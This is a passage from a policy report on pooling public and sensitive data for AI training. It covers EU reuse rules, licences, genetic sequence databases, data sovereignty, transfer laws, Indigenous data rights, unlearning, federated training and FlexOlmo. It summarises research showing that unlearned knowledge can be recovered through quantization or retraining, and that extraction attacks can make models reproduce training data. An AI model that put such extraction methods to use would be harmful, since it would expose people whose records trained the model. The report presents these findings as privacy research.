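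Under the exception, Article 32q(6) would let public bodies charge these companies more, and Article 32r(4) would let them set "special conditions" for reuse, provided these are proportionate and based on objective criteria such as economic power (reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to the proposal's explanatory text, the conditions could cover fees or the purposes of reuse, so a public body could presumably restrict AI training. COMMUNIA (2026) adds that the proposal no longer encourages standard licences.

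In June, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, discussed a compromise draft under which the price for a very large company could include the cost of collecting and producing the data, plus a reasonable return on investment. But the draft keeps the EU's high-value datasets free for everyone, so Google would apparently still get much of the most useful data for nothing.

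#### Fees without special licences

Open Future supports the higher fees but opposes the special licence terms. In its view, fees already deal with the imbalance of power, while terms that depend on the user would break up the system of standard licences. COMMUNIA likewise suggests that public bodies charge large companies for bulk downloads and fast connections but give everyone the same licence. ECMWF's experience supports this approach, since most of its customers kept paying for delivery after the data became free.

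In a discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, former member of the European Parliament Felix Reda pointed out a flaw in charging large companies for openly licensed data. Suppose a mapping agency charges Google €1 million for a file that a student gets free under CC BY. The student may post the file online, and Google may download it there. A public body can therefore charge for delivering openly licensed data, but not for the data itself. To make large companies pay towards collecting the data, it would have to forbid everyone else from passing the file on to them, so nobody's licence would be open. COMMUNIA's *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data* (2026) also argues that open licences and special conditions can't coexist.

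The Commission's two changes depend on each other more than Open Future acknowledges. Fees are enough to recover the costs of heavy downloading. But to get a share of the value that companies draw from public data, the EU has to give up standard open licences for the files concerned or raise the money in some other way, such as a tax.

The proposal could also complicate pooling, because the June draft would let each member state specify further what counts as a very large enterprise. In comments published by the Council of the EU, the Czech government objected to separate national definitions. With them, a pool of ten countries might need ten lists of companies, since a firm could count as very large in Estonia but not in Germany.

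#### Where the proposal stands

The governments expected to agree on their position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a page from a Czech industry association. They agreed on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own position.

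The Parliament is divided. Its members tabled more than 1,800 amendments in the lead committees alone. The Socialists, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left all proposed deleting Article 32r(4), according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, would keep only the higher charges. In July, Creative Commons and several library associations had asked for the deletion by signing COMMUNIA's open letter, *Protect open standard licences for public sector information*.

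In December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise reported that talks in the Parliament had paused because of disagreements within the EPP (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). The Open Data Directive therefore remains in force. Under the June draft, the new rules on reuse would not apply until 18 months after publication, so a pool founded now should plan on equal terms for companies until at least mid-2028.

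### Licences that reserve rights for a region or community

Some African researchers have written licence terms that vary by user. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, released in 2025, with African-language datasets in mind. Its name is Igbo and refers to building up a community. Users in Africa and other developing countries may use the data, including commercially, if they give credit and share what they derive from it on the same terms. Users in rich countries must also give the community money or help in kind.

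Baack and colleagues list reciprocity among their principles for open training sets and want people whose data trains models to have more than a yes-or-no choice. The Nwulite Obodo licence is a practical attempt at this. It suits a speech collection with a known group of speakers, who can receive the benefits. Its terms also reflect its purpose more openly than those of a non-commercial licence, since they let a Nigerian start-up sell what it builds.

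This licence raises the same difficulties that Europe would face. A file under it can't be merged with a CC BY-SA file and republished, for the same reason that C's river levels couldn't. An American company might download the data through a subsidiary in Nairobi. If the company breached the licence, a small community would have to sue in a foreign court, where the company might argue that training needed no permission. An EU ministry couldn't adopt such terms under the present Directive, because they treat the same use differently depending on where the user is.

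A written claim gives a community a starting point for negotiation, which a CC BY notice does not. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses its own licence, which keeps decisions about its recordings with Māori.

### The hard case: genetic sequences

Genetic sequences, which record the order of the bases in DNA or RNA, present most of the difficulties at once. Vaccine makers need them within days, poor countries often collect them, and the profits usually go elsewhere. Some sequences could also be misused.

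#### Open to all: the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration

Three public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, have shared genetic sequences since the 1980s. They copy each other's new records every day, so a genome deposited in one is available from all three. Anyone may use any record for any purpose, and the databases won't attach a restriction to a record even if the depositor asks for one.

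Much of modern biology relies on data shared without conditions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a free public archive of protein structures and on sequence collections built largely from these databases. In 2022 it made predictions for about 200 million proteins freely available. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, had tighter terms, and DeepMind later shared its weights only with academics for non-commercial work. Because the data came without conditions, the organisations that run the databases had no say in the terms of either release.

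Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the country's consent. Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine.

#### Open to those who sign: GISAID

GISAID, a database launched in 2008, was a response to that dispute. Users have to identify themselves and accept an access agreement. They must credit the laboratories that collected and submitted each sequence, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to anyone who hasn't signed. Use is free, and companies may sign too.

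GISAID's promise of credit persuaded many reluctant governments to share coronavirus genomes, and it received more than 15 million during the pandemic. In *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness* (2022), Fritz Obermeyer, Martin Jankowiak and colleagues used GISAID's records to estimate which variants would spread fastest. A public archive with no conditions would have been easier to work with, but it might well have held fewer genomes.

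The weakness of GISAID's agreement is that GISAID enforces it itself. In March 2023 it briefly suspended scientists who had analysed sequences from Wuhan market samples before the Chinese team that uploaded the data had published its own study. GISAID accused the scientists of breaking the terms, which they denied. Journalists at *Science* then found that few outsiders understood how GISAID was governed. The agreement also bans users from passing data on, which makes it awkward to publish a model trained on the data, as is the case with the IPUMS census records.

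#### Paying in vaccines: the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It provides for a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers provide benefits in return. In a pandemic emergency, these manufacturers would make available to WHO a target of 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce for the emergency, donating at least 10% of their production and supplying the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. They would also pay an annual contribution.

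The Assembly left the details to an annex, which it must adopt before any country can sign the Agreement. In early 2026 governments still disagreed about the databases. Many developing countries wanted users to register and accept a standard contract before seeing any sequence, because otherwise a company could use the data and owe nothing. European governments wanted to protect open access and feared that paperwork would slow research in an emergency.

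Reda's objection applies here too. If one database requires a contract and another offers the same sequence without one, companies will use the second. The United States, which runs one of the three open databases, left WHO in January 2026 and wouldn't be bound by the annex. Countries that wanted the contract to be effective would have to stop sending their sequences to the open databases, which would split a pool that has worked for about forty years.

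In 2024 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund, which collects money from companies that use genetic sequence data. No one has to trace which sequences a company used. Larger companies in sectors that rely on this data, including AI services that use it, are expected to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A drug maker with profits of $1.5 billion and revenue of $10 billion would contribute $15 million or $10 million. At least half of the money is meant to support Indigenous peoples and local communities. The databases stay open and payment is voluntary, so companies that don't pay keep the same access.

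## What sovereignty over shared data means

When Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples, commentators called its position "viral sovereignty". Data sovereignty extends the idea to information. It means a state's or people's authority over data about them or held by them. Governments often treat it as a single thing that they either keep or lose, but the term covers four separate claims:

1. The data stays in the country.
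2. Foreign courts and police can't reach it.
3. The country authorises each use.
4. The country can take its contribution back.

### Why one claim doesn't guarantee another

A French ministry that rents space from Microsoft in a data centre near Paris keeps its data in France. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores that data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

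Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that protects the premises much like an embassy. Luxembourg's police can't enter without Estonia's permission, so Estonia keeps legal control of the data even though it is stored abroad.

| Arrangement | Stays in the country? | Beyond foreign courts? | Country authorises each use? | Can the country take it back? |
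|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local data centre run by a foreign company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estonia's copies in Luxembourg | No | Yes, by agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Openly licensed file on a portal | Copies may be anywhere | No | No | No |
| Published model trained on a confidential file | The file can; the weights don't | Not the weights | Only before training | Not from the model |

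Many countries can't easily store all their data at home. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026) notes that Africa has well under 1% of the world's data centre capacity. For a country without its own data centres, an agreement like Estonia's may protect sovereignty better than a law requiring local storage, because such a law can push ministries towards whichever foreign company has built a data centre nearby.

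### Rules on sending data abroad

Members of a pool can't settle these claims entirely among themselves, because national and EU laws restrict what may cross borders.

#### The EU's limits on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Data may go freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Britain or South Korea. But the decision on the United States covers only companies that have signed up to a set of privacy commitments, and the 2019 decision on Japan covered businesses but not government bodies. Public authorities can instead sign a binding agreement with each other, or use an arrangement that a data-protection regulator has approved.

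The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A pool that relies on a Commission decision could therefore lose its legal basis suddenly.

European rules on data transfers apply even to records stored in Europe if people elsewhere can view them. In May 2025 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data. TikTok appealed.

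Trained models are a harder case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data is insignificant. If the developer can't, sending the weights abroad may count as transferring personal data.

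#### The American rule on bulk data

A US rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that would give "countries of concern" access to sensitive data about Americans. CU Anschutz's guide, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Under the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), Americans may not sell or license such data in bulk to buyers linked to these countries. "Bulk" means more than 100 people's genomes, for example, or more than 10,000 people's health records. The rule covers de-identified and encrypted records too. Georgia Tech warns its researchers that there is no minimum for government-related data, such as precise location data from listed sensitive sites.

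The rule also affects pools that include none of these countries. An American hospital that licenses bulk records to a Japanese company has to forbid the company by contract from passing them to a country of concern.

The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, has a large exemption for the official business of the US government and work under its grants, contracts and other agreements. This rule alone would therefore not stop a federal agency from joining a pool with China, but other rules might. The University of Washington's *Does Dept. of Justice Data Security Protection Rule Apply?* notes that the National Institutes of Health has separate restrictions.

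It is less certain whether the rule covers pools of universities. The Justice Department has said that research partnerships fall outside the rule if they involve no payment or "other consideration". Members of a pool don't pay each other, but they do exchange data, which a lawyer could call consideration. The department also gives the example of a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data. Licensing that chatbot to a buyer linked to a country of concern can be as unlawful as licensing the records.

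#### China's export controls

*The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) counts China's controls among the strictest in the world. An organisation needs an official security assessment before it exports "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Under the rules as relaxed in March 2024, it also needs one to export the ordinary personal data of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. Smaller exports of sensitive data need a standard contract or a certificate.

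State bodies face a tighter rule, which matters more for a pool of government data. They must keep the personal data they handle in mainland China, and can send it abroad only when truly necessary and after an assessment. But Chinese researchers may freely send foreign partners data from academic cooperation if the data is neither personal nor important.

| Rules | Pools they rule out | Pools they allow | Unclear cases |
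|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Identifiable records sent to a country without approved safeguards | Weather readings, laws and anonymous statistics; personal records within the EU or under an approved agreement | Weights that may have memorised personal data |
| United States | Bulk sensitive records sold or licensed to buyers linked to the six countries | Non-personal data; pools with other countries that ban onward transfer; official federal projects | Universities exchanging records without payment |
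| China | Important data or state-held personal data exported without an assessment | Research data that is neither personal nor important | Data that officials might later classify as important |

Suppose a German, an American and a Chinese hospital each want to contribute 20,000 lung scans to a shared archive. The German hospital needs a contract or another approved safeguard, and has to check that the Chinese state's powers don't make that safeguard worthless. The American hospital exceeds the limit of 10,000 patients and needs an exemption, such as a federal grant for the project. The Chinese hospital needs an official assessment. If each contributed only 5,000 scans, the American rule would no longer apply and the Chinese hospital could use a standard contract. The German hospital would have the same duties, because the GDPR has no minimum.

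Weather services avoid nearly all of these rules. Medical pools have the most to satisfy, which is a strong reason to at first admit only countries with compatible laws.

### Indigenous peoples' authority over their data

All these rules assume that the state, or an organisation under its laws, is the right party to decide. Many Indigenous peoples dispute this. From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a people who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood samples to researchers at Arizona State University for what they believed was a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university paid a total of $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples.

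The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every FAIR principle even if the people it describes never agreed to its use. Under CARE, developers would need a community's approval before training a model on its pooled data, and the community would have to benefit from the model. The developers would also have to explain how they use the data and consider harm to the group as well as to individuals.

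Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud, and within ten days it had more than 300 hours of labelled speech. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system, which now transcribes the language with about 92% accuracy. It has turned down companies that wanted the data.

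Te Hiku can't control Māori speech that it doesn't hold. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio among the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its campaign. Te Hiku's developers objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission.

New Zealand's government holds Māori data, including patient files, census returns and old recordings. If it offered these to a pool but kept them on its own servers, with a veto over every use and a right to leave, New Zealand would have full sovereignty over the data without giving Māori any. Māori at least have leaders who can speak for them. In 2019 the national statistics office signed an agreement with a group of iwi (tribal) leaders to work as equals on data.

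The Sámi are a harder case because they live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so no single state can speak for them. The organizers of a Nordic health pool could consult the Sámi parliaments in the three Nordic countries, but health registers there generally don't record who is Sámi, so nobody could easily identify their records.

Leaving out a community's records can harm its members, because a diagnostic model trained on few Māori patients may work worse for Māori. Supporters of CARE can reply that Māori should decide for themselves whether to accept that risk. But a Māori patient may want to contribute to cancer research when iwi leaders object, or refuse when they approve. The best rule for a pool is probably to ask individuals about records that concern one person, and the community about recordings, traditional knowledge and any study of the group as a whole. ODET reports that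 African participants in its workshops similarly said individual consent fits poorly where people hold knowledge in common.

### Taking data back after training

The Havasupai could get their blood samples back because the samples were objects in a freezer. A trained model doesn't keep each country's files separate. Each batch of training data shifts the model's weights slightly, and later batches build on those shifts, so developers can't subtract one country's share afterwards.

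#### What unlearning achieves

A common method of machine unlearning trains the finished model in reverse on the unwanted text, so that it gets worse at predicting that text, while ordinary training on other text protects its general ability. This takes far less computation than full retraining, but the results so far are poor.

*MUSE* (2024), by Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues, tested eight unlearning methods on language models trained on Harry Potter books or news articles. Most stopped the models from repeating the text, at least to some degree, but only one avoided leaving strong signs that the text had been in the training data. The methods often damaged the models' general ability, and they worked poorly for large removals or several requests in a row. A data pool would face repeated requests if its members left one by one.

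Much of the supposedly removed material also remains in the weights. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models unlearned with methods that protect general ability retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model smaller, raised the figure to 83%. Also in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, which restored 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts.

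These failures are most serious when a pool publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then compress or retrain the model. If a ministry keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a website, outsiders can't do either. In that case, unlearning may be good enough to stop a chatbot from repeating an outdated report, but it's too unreliable for patient files.

#### What retraining costs

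Retraining without the withdrawn data is the only dependable remedy, and its cost varies widely between models. ECMWF's developers trained an early version of AIFS in about a week on 64 processors, or roughly 10,750 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $21,500. Meta used 30.8 million processor-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which would cost about $62 million at the same price. A weather pool could therefore afford to promise retraining whenever a member leaves, but a pool that had built a large language model from scratch could not.

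Language pools can reduce the computing needed to remove a country's data by training on their members' text last. For example, a developer might train a model on four trillion tokens from the web, save a copy of the weights, and then continue training on 100 billion tokens of pooled government text. Removing one country's files would then mean repeating only the second stage, which takes about a fortieth of the original computing. Building a model from separately trained parts, one for each country, could reduce the computing further.

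If a country withdraws its data, a pool that already retrains every year can leave that country's files out of the next version. The country then waits six months on average, at almost no extra cost to the other members. But this covers only the pool's own copies of the model. If the weights are public, others can keep using earlier versions, so a country that might want to withdraw should object to publication before anything else.

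Regulators can sometimes order a developer to delete models trained on misused data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos it had wrongly kept. A court could make a similar order against a pool if one member had contributed records unlawfully, and every member would lose the model. All members therefore have an interest in checking the legal basis of each file.

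Withdrawing a country's data may also affect the model less than governments expect. Norway's Mímir models did about as well without a billion words of newspapers. A country that leaves a text pool protects its own data but gains little bargaining power, unless its records are scarce. Keeping the most sensitive data out of training avoids the need to withdraw it later. According to ODET, a voice-based emergency reporting project in Malawi keeps its long-term speech training data separate from people's emergency reports, which it typically deletes after use.

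### Attempts at common rules

In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson (2024) finds few binding international rules on data and doubts that more are coming soon, because the United States, China and India all want room to set their own. In July 2024, negotiators at the World Trade Organization settled a text on digital trade that contained no binding rule on the free flow of data and didn't mention AI.

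The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework treats sovereignty and cross-border sharing as compatible. It calls for African states to be able to govern their own data and to align their laws so that data can move between them. Small countries need both, since few have enough data or computing power on their own. The Framework isn't binding, but governments use it as a model. In June 2026, officials and others in Guinea began preparing a national strategy in line with it, with help from the UN's Economic Commission for Africa (ECA's *Guinea lays the foundations for a trusted and inclusive National Data Governance* (2026)). Binding rules take longer. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

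The UN's main effort is a working group on data governance with 27 governments and 27 non-state members. In September 2024, the General Assembly called for the group in the Global Digital Compact and asked for a report by its 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. The group is working on principles, on making data systems compatible, on sharing benefits and on data flows.

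The United States and the Gambia both appealed to sovereignty at the first meeting of the UN CSTD working group in May 2025, but the United States did so to avoid common rules and the Gambia to get rules that would strengthen its position. According to UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the American delegation wanted countries to govern data nationally, "consistent with state sovereignty", and the group to share information instead of writing universal principles. The Gambia wanted the group's report to cover data sovereignty and self-determination, along with ways to finance poorer countries' needs.

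The two sides also disagreed about how to handle dissent. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the report to record differing views where members couldn't reach consensus. The United States wanted every published output, even a summary of dissent, to require consensus, which would let any member block it.

The report is unfinished. The group discussed a first draft in June 2026 and met again in September and November to continue its work, according to *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Zhang (2026), in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, told governments in July that the group's parent commission would consider the report in April 2027 and then send it to the General Assembly. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network of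 governments, companies and charities, has urged the group to treat training data separately from the prompts people type into a finished model, because data is much harder to withdraw after training.

Even a finished report would only make recommendations. Its influence may depend on the UN's review of the whole Compact in 2027. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that officials may settle the scope of that review before a new Secretary-General takes office in January. China has meanwhile backed a separate venue, the World Data Organization. Xinhua (2026) reports that the organization, founded in Beijing in March 2026, has more than 100 members and has started a committee on shipping and trade data. Governments that want common rules may soon have to choose among several sets.

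### Do sovereignty claims protect citizens or governments?

A government that talks about sovereignty may mainly want to keep information from its own people. South African law forbids officials from asking why someone wants public records, but participants in an ODET consultation in Pretoria said that officials regularly ask anyway. They also said that officials refuse to release documents in formats software can process, and that access depends more on who is asking than on the purpose. A ministry that behaves this way could cite sovereignty to refuse a pool's request for harmless data.

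Sovereignty can also increase the state's power over people. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia. This makes the data easier for Russian police to get, and Russians who criticise their government have more to fear from those police than from foreign ones. Zimbabwe's leaders also exercised state authority when they let a foreign company have images of their citizens' faces.

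The best reply is that citizens can usually enforce their rights only at home. A Malawian farmer has little chance of suing a company in California, but might complain to a regulator in Lilongwe or vote against a minister. If the data leaves on terms that nobody at home can enforce, the farmer loses those weak remedies. Anita Gurumurthy, of the Indian non-profit IT for Change, adds that individual rights miss harms to whole groups, and argues for collective rights in data as well (Gurumurthy 2026, in *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*).

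The reply works only where people have remedies at home. Taiwan's Constitutional Court provided an example in August 2022, when it ruled on the national health insurance database, which researchers had long used. It found that denying people any right to stop the reuse of their records for other purposes was unconstitutional, and gave the authorities three years to change the law. Taiwan had controlled the database throughout, but its sovereignty over the data did not protect patients until the court gave them a claim against their own state.

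The objection therefore holds for storing data at home, which does little for citizens by itself, and for authorisation if a minister decides alone. It is weaker against limits on foreign legal reach, because keeping foreign police out of a patient's file helps the patient whatever the government's motives.

A pool can test its members' claims to sovereignty by asking what their citizens can do. It could require each government to publish every use it authorises, have an independent regulator approve the release of personal records, and let people opt out. People have to be able to opt out before training begins, because one patient is much less likely than a departing country to get a model retrained.

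## Training together without a central copy

Records about people are the hardest government data to pool, because transfer rules often stop a hospital or ministry from sending a copy abroad. Countries can still use these records jointly without moving them. With remote access, researchers send commands to the system that holds the data. With federated training, the data holders pass a model back and forth. Each holder can also train its own part of a model, and someone joins the parts later.

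### Remote access

Remote access lets approved users compute on data inside the holder's own system and take out only checked results. A researcher applies with a project, and the holder removes names from the records and makes them available on its own servers. The researcher logs in to a desktop with no open internet connection and no way to copy files out. When the analysis is finished, the researcher asks to take out a table, and staff check that it doesn't identify anyone, for example through a row that describes only two patients.

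Several public bodies already restrict access to sensitive records in similar ways. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* mentions the US National Institutes of Health, which gives researchers controlled access to de-identified health data from more than a million Americans, and Eurostat's microdata service.

Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* that researchers have to see the records on screen to work with them, and no software can stop them from noting down what they see. Cumbersome security makes this more tempting. England's OpenSAFELY platform avoids the problem by having researchers write their programs using made-up records. The platform then runs the programs on the real records and lists every run in a public log. In 2020 its founders used it to study Covid deaths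 among 17 million adults without browsing anyone's file. This approach works well for precise questions, but less well when someone has to look at odd cases, such as mislabelled scans.

Remote access opens only one country's system at a time. A researcher with accounts in Finland and Portugal can compare tables from both but can't combine the records. The researcher could train a model in Finland, get approval to take it out, and continue training it in Portugal. But a model tends to lose some of what it learned earlier when it trains on new data, and each transfer needs another check.

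### Federated training

Federated training trains one model at several sites that exchange model updates and keep their records. One round has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every country.
2. Each country trains the model on its own records for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each country sends back the changes in the weights, called an update, and the number of records it used.
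4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

Owkin, a French-American company, uses this arrangement with hospitals, according to the German Marshall Fund. The usual way to average comes from Brendan McMahan, Eider Moore, Daniel Ramage and colleagues at Google, who published it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017):

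new weight = old weight + Σ (nₖ / n) × uₖ

Here uₖ is the change that country k proposes, nₖ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records.

Suppose country A has 600,000 records, B has 300,000 and C has 100,000. After one round of training, their updates to a particular weight are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The coordinator computes:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.37

C's records alone would have changed the model by 1.0, but the combined change was 0.37. Without C it would have been 0.30, so C's 100,000 patients added only 0.07.

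| How the coordinator weights the updates | A | B | C | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of records | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.37 |
| By the square root of that number | 47% | 33% | 19% | 0.45 |
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.57 |

Weighting by records treats every patient alike, and it usually gives the lowest error across all patients. But if C's population differs, perhaps because it is older or a different strain of a disease is common there, the shared model will serve C worst. Equal weights help C, but then each of its patients counts six times as much as one of A's. No formula can settle which is fairer, so the members have to choose. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Elinor Ostrom's rules for governing commons to federated consortia. One of those rules is that people affected by a rule can help change it, which is a good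 reason not to accept the software's default weights.

Weighting by records also gives members a reason to exaggerate how many they have. If C claimed to have 900,000 records, the change would be 0.65. No other member could count C's records to check the claim, so an auditor would have to visit.

An easier remedy is for C to fine-tune the finished model on its own patients' records. C then gets a model that fits its population while keeping most of the benefit of the others' records, and the others lose nothing.

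#### Does it work as well as a central copy?

If each country took one training step per round, using all its records, the weighted average would exactly match the step a central computer would have taken with the pooled records. But exchanging results after every step is slow, so in practice each country takes many steps between exchanges. The local models then drift apart, and their average may not suit any country particularly well.

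Exchanging a large model also requires a lot of data traffic. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so each country would transfer 2.8 terabytes by sending and receiving it in each of 100 rounds. According to *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), lower performance and the overhead of synchronizing sites have limited federated training of language models. Models for medical images can be more than a hundred times smaller.

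Oliver Lester Saldanha and colleagues compared swarm learning with central training in *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology* (2022). In swarm learning, a form of federated training, the sites merge their model weights without a central coordinator. The researchers trained models to predict from microscope images whether a bowel tumour had a mutation in the BRAF gene that affects treatment. Most of the patients were in Germany, and the rest were in Northern Ireland and the United States.

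The team tested the models on British patients from a separate trial. It measured how often a model ranked a patient with the mutation above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Models trained on one group of patients scored 0.71 to 0.74. A model trained on all three groups in one place scored 0.76, and the swarm models scored 0.76 to 0.77.

Federated training matched central training on this task. Pooling improved results modestly, and three groups of similar images are a fairly easy case. The comparison also required a central copy of the data, which most pools of this kind can't make.

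Sarthak Pati, Ujjwal Baid, Brandon Edwards and colleagues describe their much larger project in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022). Hospitals at 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, using scans from 6,314 patients. The model was 33% better than one trained on 231 public cases at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove. There was no central model for comparison, but the project showed that dozens of hospitals could run the method, and that pooling helps a great deal when each hospital sees few cases.

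Sites still need to harmonise their data for federated training. Lehväslaiho and colleagues require every site to use a shared data model, with the same fields and codes. Errors are also harder to find, since nobody can look through all the records and notice that one hospital draws tumour outlines differently.

### Parts trained separately: FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and several universities, lets data owners work at different times and without exchanging updates. It works as follows:

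1. Everyone starts from the same public model, which the team trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each owner copies certain layers of the public model to make its own module and trains the module on its own data. The public model runs alongside but stays frozen, so training doesn't change it.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its module handles.
4. The owners hand over their modules and lists. The lists together form a router, which picks up to four modules for each token at each layer of the model and combines their results.

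Because every module learned to work with the same public model, the modules also work reasonably well with each other. In a test with four modules, dropping this feature cut the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

An owner who leaves takes its module and list out of the model. None of the remaining weights were trained on that owner's data, so the removal is complete, which current unlearning methods can't guarantee. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. Copies that other people have already downloaded still contain the module.

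The team trained seven modules on material such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, which stood in for private collections. It then compared the combined model with the public one on 31 tasks.

| Tasks | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Understanding scientific papers | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
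| Average of all task groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41%, but the gain calculated from the averages in their results is 24%. Much of that gain comes from mathematics and coding, because the public model had trained on general web text and could do very little of either. Without those two groups, the average rises from 50.8 to 56.7, a gain of 12%.

Keeping the data separate lowered performance, but not by much. In the test with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a model trained centrally on half the data with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 for one trained centrally on all the data with twice the computing.

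FlexOlmo is promising for text, but no ministry or hospital has shown that it works on patient records or scans. Each data owner also trained on 50 billion tokens, about half of the EU institutions' translation database. The computing is affordable. The public model took 512 processors three days to train, so at the same rate 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 processor-hours, or some $3,700 at $2 an hour. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because the public model has to run alongside. A country with less text could train on it several times, but repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the text.

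| | Remote access | Federated training | Separately trained parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the country | Checked results | An update every round | One finished module |
| Do members work at the same time? | No | Yes | No |
| How a member's data leaves a finished model | Retraining | Retraining | Removing the module |
| Best evidence so far | Official statistics and health research | Medical images | Text |

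### What models and updates reveal

None of these methods guarantees privacy, because whatever leaves the country is derived from the records. A model can memorise pieces of its training data, storing them in a form that can be extracted later. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Eric Wallace and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and addresses.

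Shi and colleagues ran a similar attack on FlexOlmo. They prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents from its training data and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that never trained on the documents | 0.1% |
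| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Model trained further on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |
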